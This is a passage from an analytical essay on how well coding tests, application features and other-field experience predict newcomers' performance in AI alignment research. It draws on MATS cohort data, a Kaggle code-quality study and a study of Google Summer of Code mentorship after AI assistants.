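The test predicted admission fairly well, probably in part because reviewers could consider the scores. It didn't predict the ratings. The analyst calls this a robust finding and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

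However, mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, which can hide a real relationship between coding skill and performance. Suppose coding skill and research judgment are unrelated among applicants, both are normally distributed, and they matter equally for performance. Among all applicants, coding then correlates with performance at 0.71. Now suppose the programme weights coding twice as heavily as judgment and admits the top 10% of applicants. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.01. Applicants with mediocre coding scores get in only if their judgment is outstanding, so they perform about as well as the strong coders, even though coding still matters just as much.

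If the programme had weighted the two skills equally, the correlation among the people it admitted would still have been about 0.38. MATS's three correlations average about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so they don't fit that case well. More likely, coding matters less to mentors than judgment does, or MATS gave coding too much weight. Noise in the ratings could also explain part of the result. This supports giving the test less weight, but it doesn't show that MATS could admit people who can't code and get the same results.

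Other information from the applications didn't predict the ratings well either. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, coding scores, education, publications and reviewers' scores together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts. Much of a fellow's performance seems to depend on things that applications don't contain, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor get on. The ratings are also fairly crude. Mentors scored four qualities, but MATS's data suggest these scores mostly reflected one overall impression.

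MATS has tried testing judgment directly. For its tenth cohort, many mentors asked applicants to take a research-taste test that involved evaluating a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examined whether the test predicted which of the 393 applicants who took it would be ranked by at least one mentor as someone they might take. It did so only modestly, with an AUC of 0.63, about as well as MATS's overall application score did for the same people (0.62).

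The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something different. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on it and 12% of those who fell below. But these rankings only show what mentors were looking for, because nobody had yet rated how the applicants did once they arrived.

MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the taste test. They averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the applicants who exceeded expectations (64.4). The flagged group may not be typical, because reviewers could have looked harder at suspiciously good answers. Even so, a model can apparently help someone appear to have excellent research judgment, at least on a written exercise.

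These data cannot show that AI has made coding less important. Coding assistants were already in wide use when the seventh cohort applied, and the comparison includes no cohort from before then. MATS's applicants, mentors and selection process also changed over the period. To detect an effect of AI, an analyst would need ratings from before and after assistants became common, ideally from the same mentors and of people with a similar range of coding scores.

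### What a code sample still tells a mentor

Evidence from Kaggle, the machine learning competition site, also seems at first to show that coding skill hardly matters. Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026), in *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, compared 45,443 competition entries, the best from each team in each contest. Entries by people with Kaggle's expert rank for code did practically no better than those by everyone else. But an entry by someone with the expert rank for competitions beat one by someone without it 61% of the time.

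But people earn the code rank when other users vote for their notebooks, so it measures popularity more than skill. They earn the competition rank by doing well in competitions, so it isn't surprising that those who rank highly keep doing well.

Mignard and colleagues also ran automatic checks on the code, which were more informative. How well an entry followed general Python conventions was almost unrelated to its score. Entries that broke rules specific to machine learning, such as the rule to set a random seed, did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.13. This is only an association, and the checks didn't cover most of the errors that would ruin an alignment experiment. Still, it suggests that newcomers who want to learn some engineering should focus on the parts specific to machine learning rather than on tidy code.

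Mentors used to learn a lot about newcomers by reading their code. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied how AI has changed this in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors on open-source software projects. They read more than three years of the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

Mentors said that a good proposal or a completed starter task no longer shows what an applicant can do. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. This fits what Balepur and colleagues found with students' websites.

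Mentors therefore spend more time checking. One described contributors who submitted 5,000 lines of code and expected a full review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor disclosed using AI, because the mentor then ran extra tests. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer keep up.

AI helped mentors too, for example by giving contributors quick feedback before a person looked at their work. But Xing and colleagues found that mentors still had to work out what a contributor understood. The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, so their study can't show how much the newcomers were learning.

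Some organisations now rely on a long record of earlier contributions, or watch applicants write code over a shared screen. Both methods are harder on outsiders. A psychologist who could run a good experiment with an agent might have no earlier contributions and do badly at live coding. If alignment programmes respond in the same way, assistants could make the field harder to enter even while making the research easier.

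Other mentors ask contributors to explain their work, with questions such as "How did you check it?" Xing and colleagues think this is better than trying to determine whether AI wrote the code, which mentors found nearly impossible. The mentor finds out what the newcomer understands, and the newcomer learns from the conversation. This approach also suits people from other fields, because a psychologist who wrote none of the code can still explain why an experiment needs a control group trained on honest dialogues.

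### Do people bring judgment with them from other fields?

MATS's scoring formula for its tenth cohort assumed that much of a person's research ability doesn't carry over from a distant field. For applicants to empirical projects, the formula in MATS's data was

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

and machine learning engineering made up half of the technical part. The formula multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the project, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If all the parts use the same scale, an excellent researcher from a distant field loses 0.50 × 0.40, or 20% of the maximum score. Someone with no machine learning engineering skill at all loses 17.5%. A senior psychologist whose work counted as distant would therefore lose more for being a psychologist than for being unable to train a model.

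The formula reflects what its designers believed, and they may have been wrong. No published study compares how well newcomers from different fields choose alignment projects. Some kinds of judgment probably carry over much better than others.

Newcomers who have designed experiments for years already know how to choose a control group and rule out confounds. Models are also getting good at designing experiments, so this advantage over other newcomers may not last. Knowing what deception is, and how to tell it from an honest mistake, may stay valuable for longer. Turning a vague worry into a good test takes this kind of knowledge, and METR's results suggest that models are still bad at that task.

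Newcomers are much less likely to know which questions matter in alignment, which ones others have already answered, and how language models tend to behave. Baig and colleagues recorded discussions between their researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. So even among people already working in AI safety, about a third of disagreements depended on knowledge of the field that a newcomer mostly wouldn't have.

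An agent can help with some of this by searching for earlier work in minutes, and a newcomer who runs 25 small experiments a month will soon learn a lot about how models behave. The agent can't as easily tell them which results other researchers will care about. One MATS organiser said in 2025 that many technical mentors care mainly about people's ability to do the research at hand, and think that taste can be learned on the job. If those mentors are right, newcomers can start without taste as long as they have someone to learn it from.

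Mentors matter most for the skills that Nanda says give slow feedback. A newcomer may need months to learn that nobody finds the project interesting, but a mentor can often predict this from a one-page proposal. Baig and colleagues' researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. At that pace, a mentor with an hour a week could comment on six. If that hour prevented one bad 30-hour project, it would save the newcomer far more time than the mentor spent. Reviewing 5,000 lines of code would take the mentor much longer than an hour.

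But a newcomer shouldn't treat one mentor's opinion as final. The safety researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked, and 17% of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal. The mentor's reasons are therefore more useful than the verdict. If a mentor rejects the sales-dialogue experiment because someone has already run it, the newcomer can look up the earlier result. If the mentor expects the effect to be too small to measure, an agent could test a rough version in an afternoon, using a prompt instead of fine-tuning, and the newcomer could bring the result to the next meeting.
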